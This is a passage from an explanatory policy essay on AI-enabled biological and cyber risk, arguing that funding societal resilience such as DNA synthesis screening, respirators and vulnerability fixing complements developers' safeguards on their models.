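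Another objection is that attacks can spread faster than defences. A worm can spread across the internet in hours, and a virus can spread worldwide before anyone has made a vaccine. For software, early access to AI models lets defenders fix flaws before an attack begins. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model too restricted to find flaws is also useless to defenders, while determined attackers can train their own. For pathogens, the best reply is to rely first on defences that can be set up in advance without knowing the pathogen, such as respirators and clean air. These could limit an outbreak until a vaccine arrives, though perhaps not if the pathogen is extremely contagious. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible.

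The third problem is a lack of money. The Institute for Progress counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. The new US policy requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test the screening software, but the institute will do so only if it has the funds. Narayanan and Kapoor think this neglect has a political cause, because resilience requires legislators and many agencies to cooperate, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such restrictions may also divert money and attention from repairing weak computer systems.

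The neglect is hard to justify on cost. If a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 came once every 50 years, better preparation that cut deaths by a tenth would save an average of 40,000 lives a year. By Weitzman's rough method, the life of someone who consumes $10,000 a year is worth $1 million, so the preparation would be worth up to $40 billion a year. Most of it would also help against natural pandemics, so it would be a good investment even if no terrorist ever used AI.

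Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has some political support. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for it in a June 2026 open letter, published as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NTI reports that major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, which would stop careless competitors from undercutting them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might also adopt American rules to keep selling in the United States.

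Society can build resilience while developers keep safeguards on their models. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and the Institute for Progress wants to delay bad actors' access to the most dangerous abilities while defences improve. Better defences also reduce the damage a successful attack would do, so a developer could eventually let its models help with more biological research without adding to the expected deaths. But it can only count defences that exist. A developer that releases a model in December 2026 cannot lower its estimate of the risk because of a screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027, or respirators that nobody has bought.
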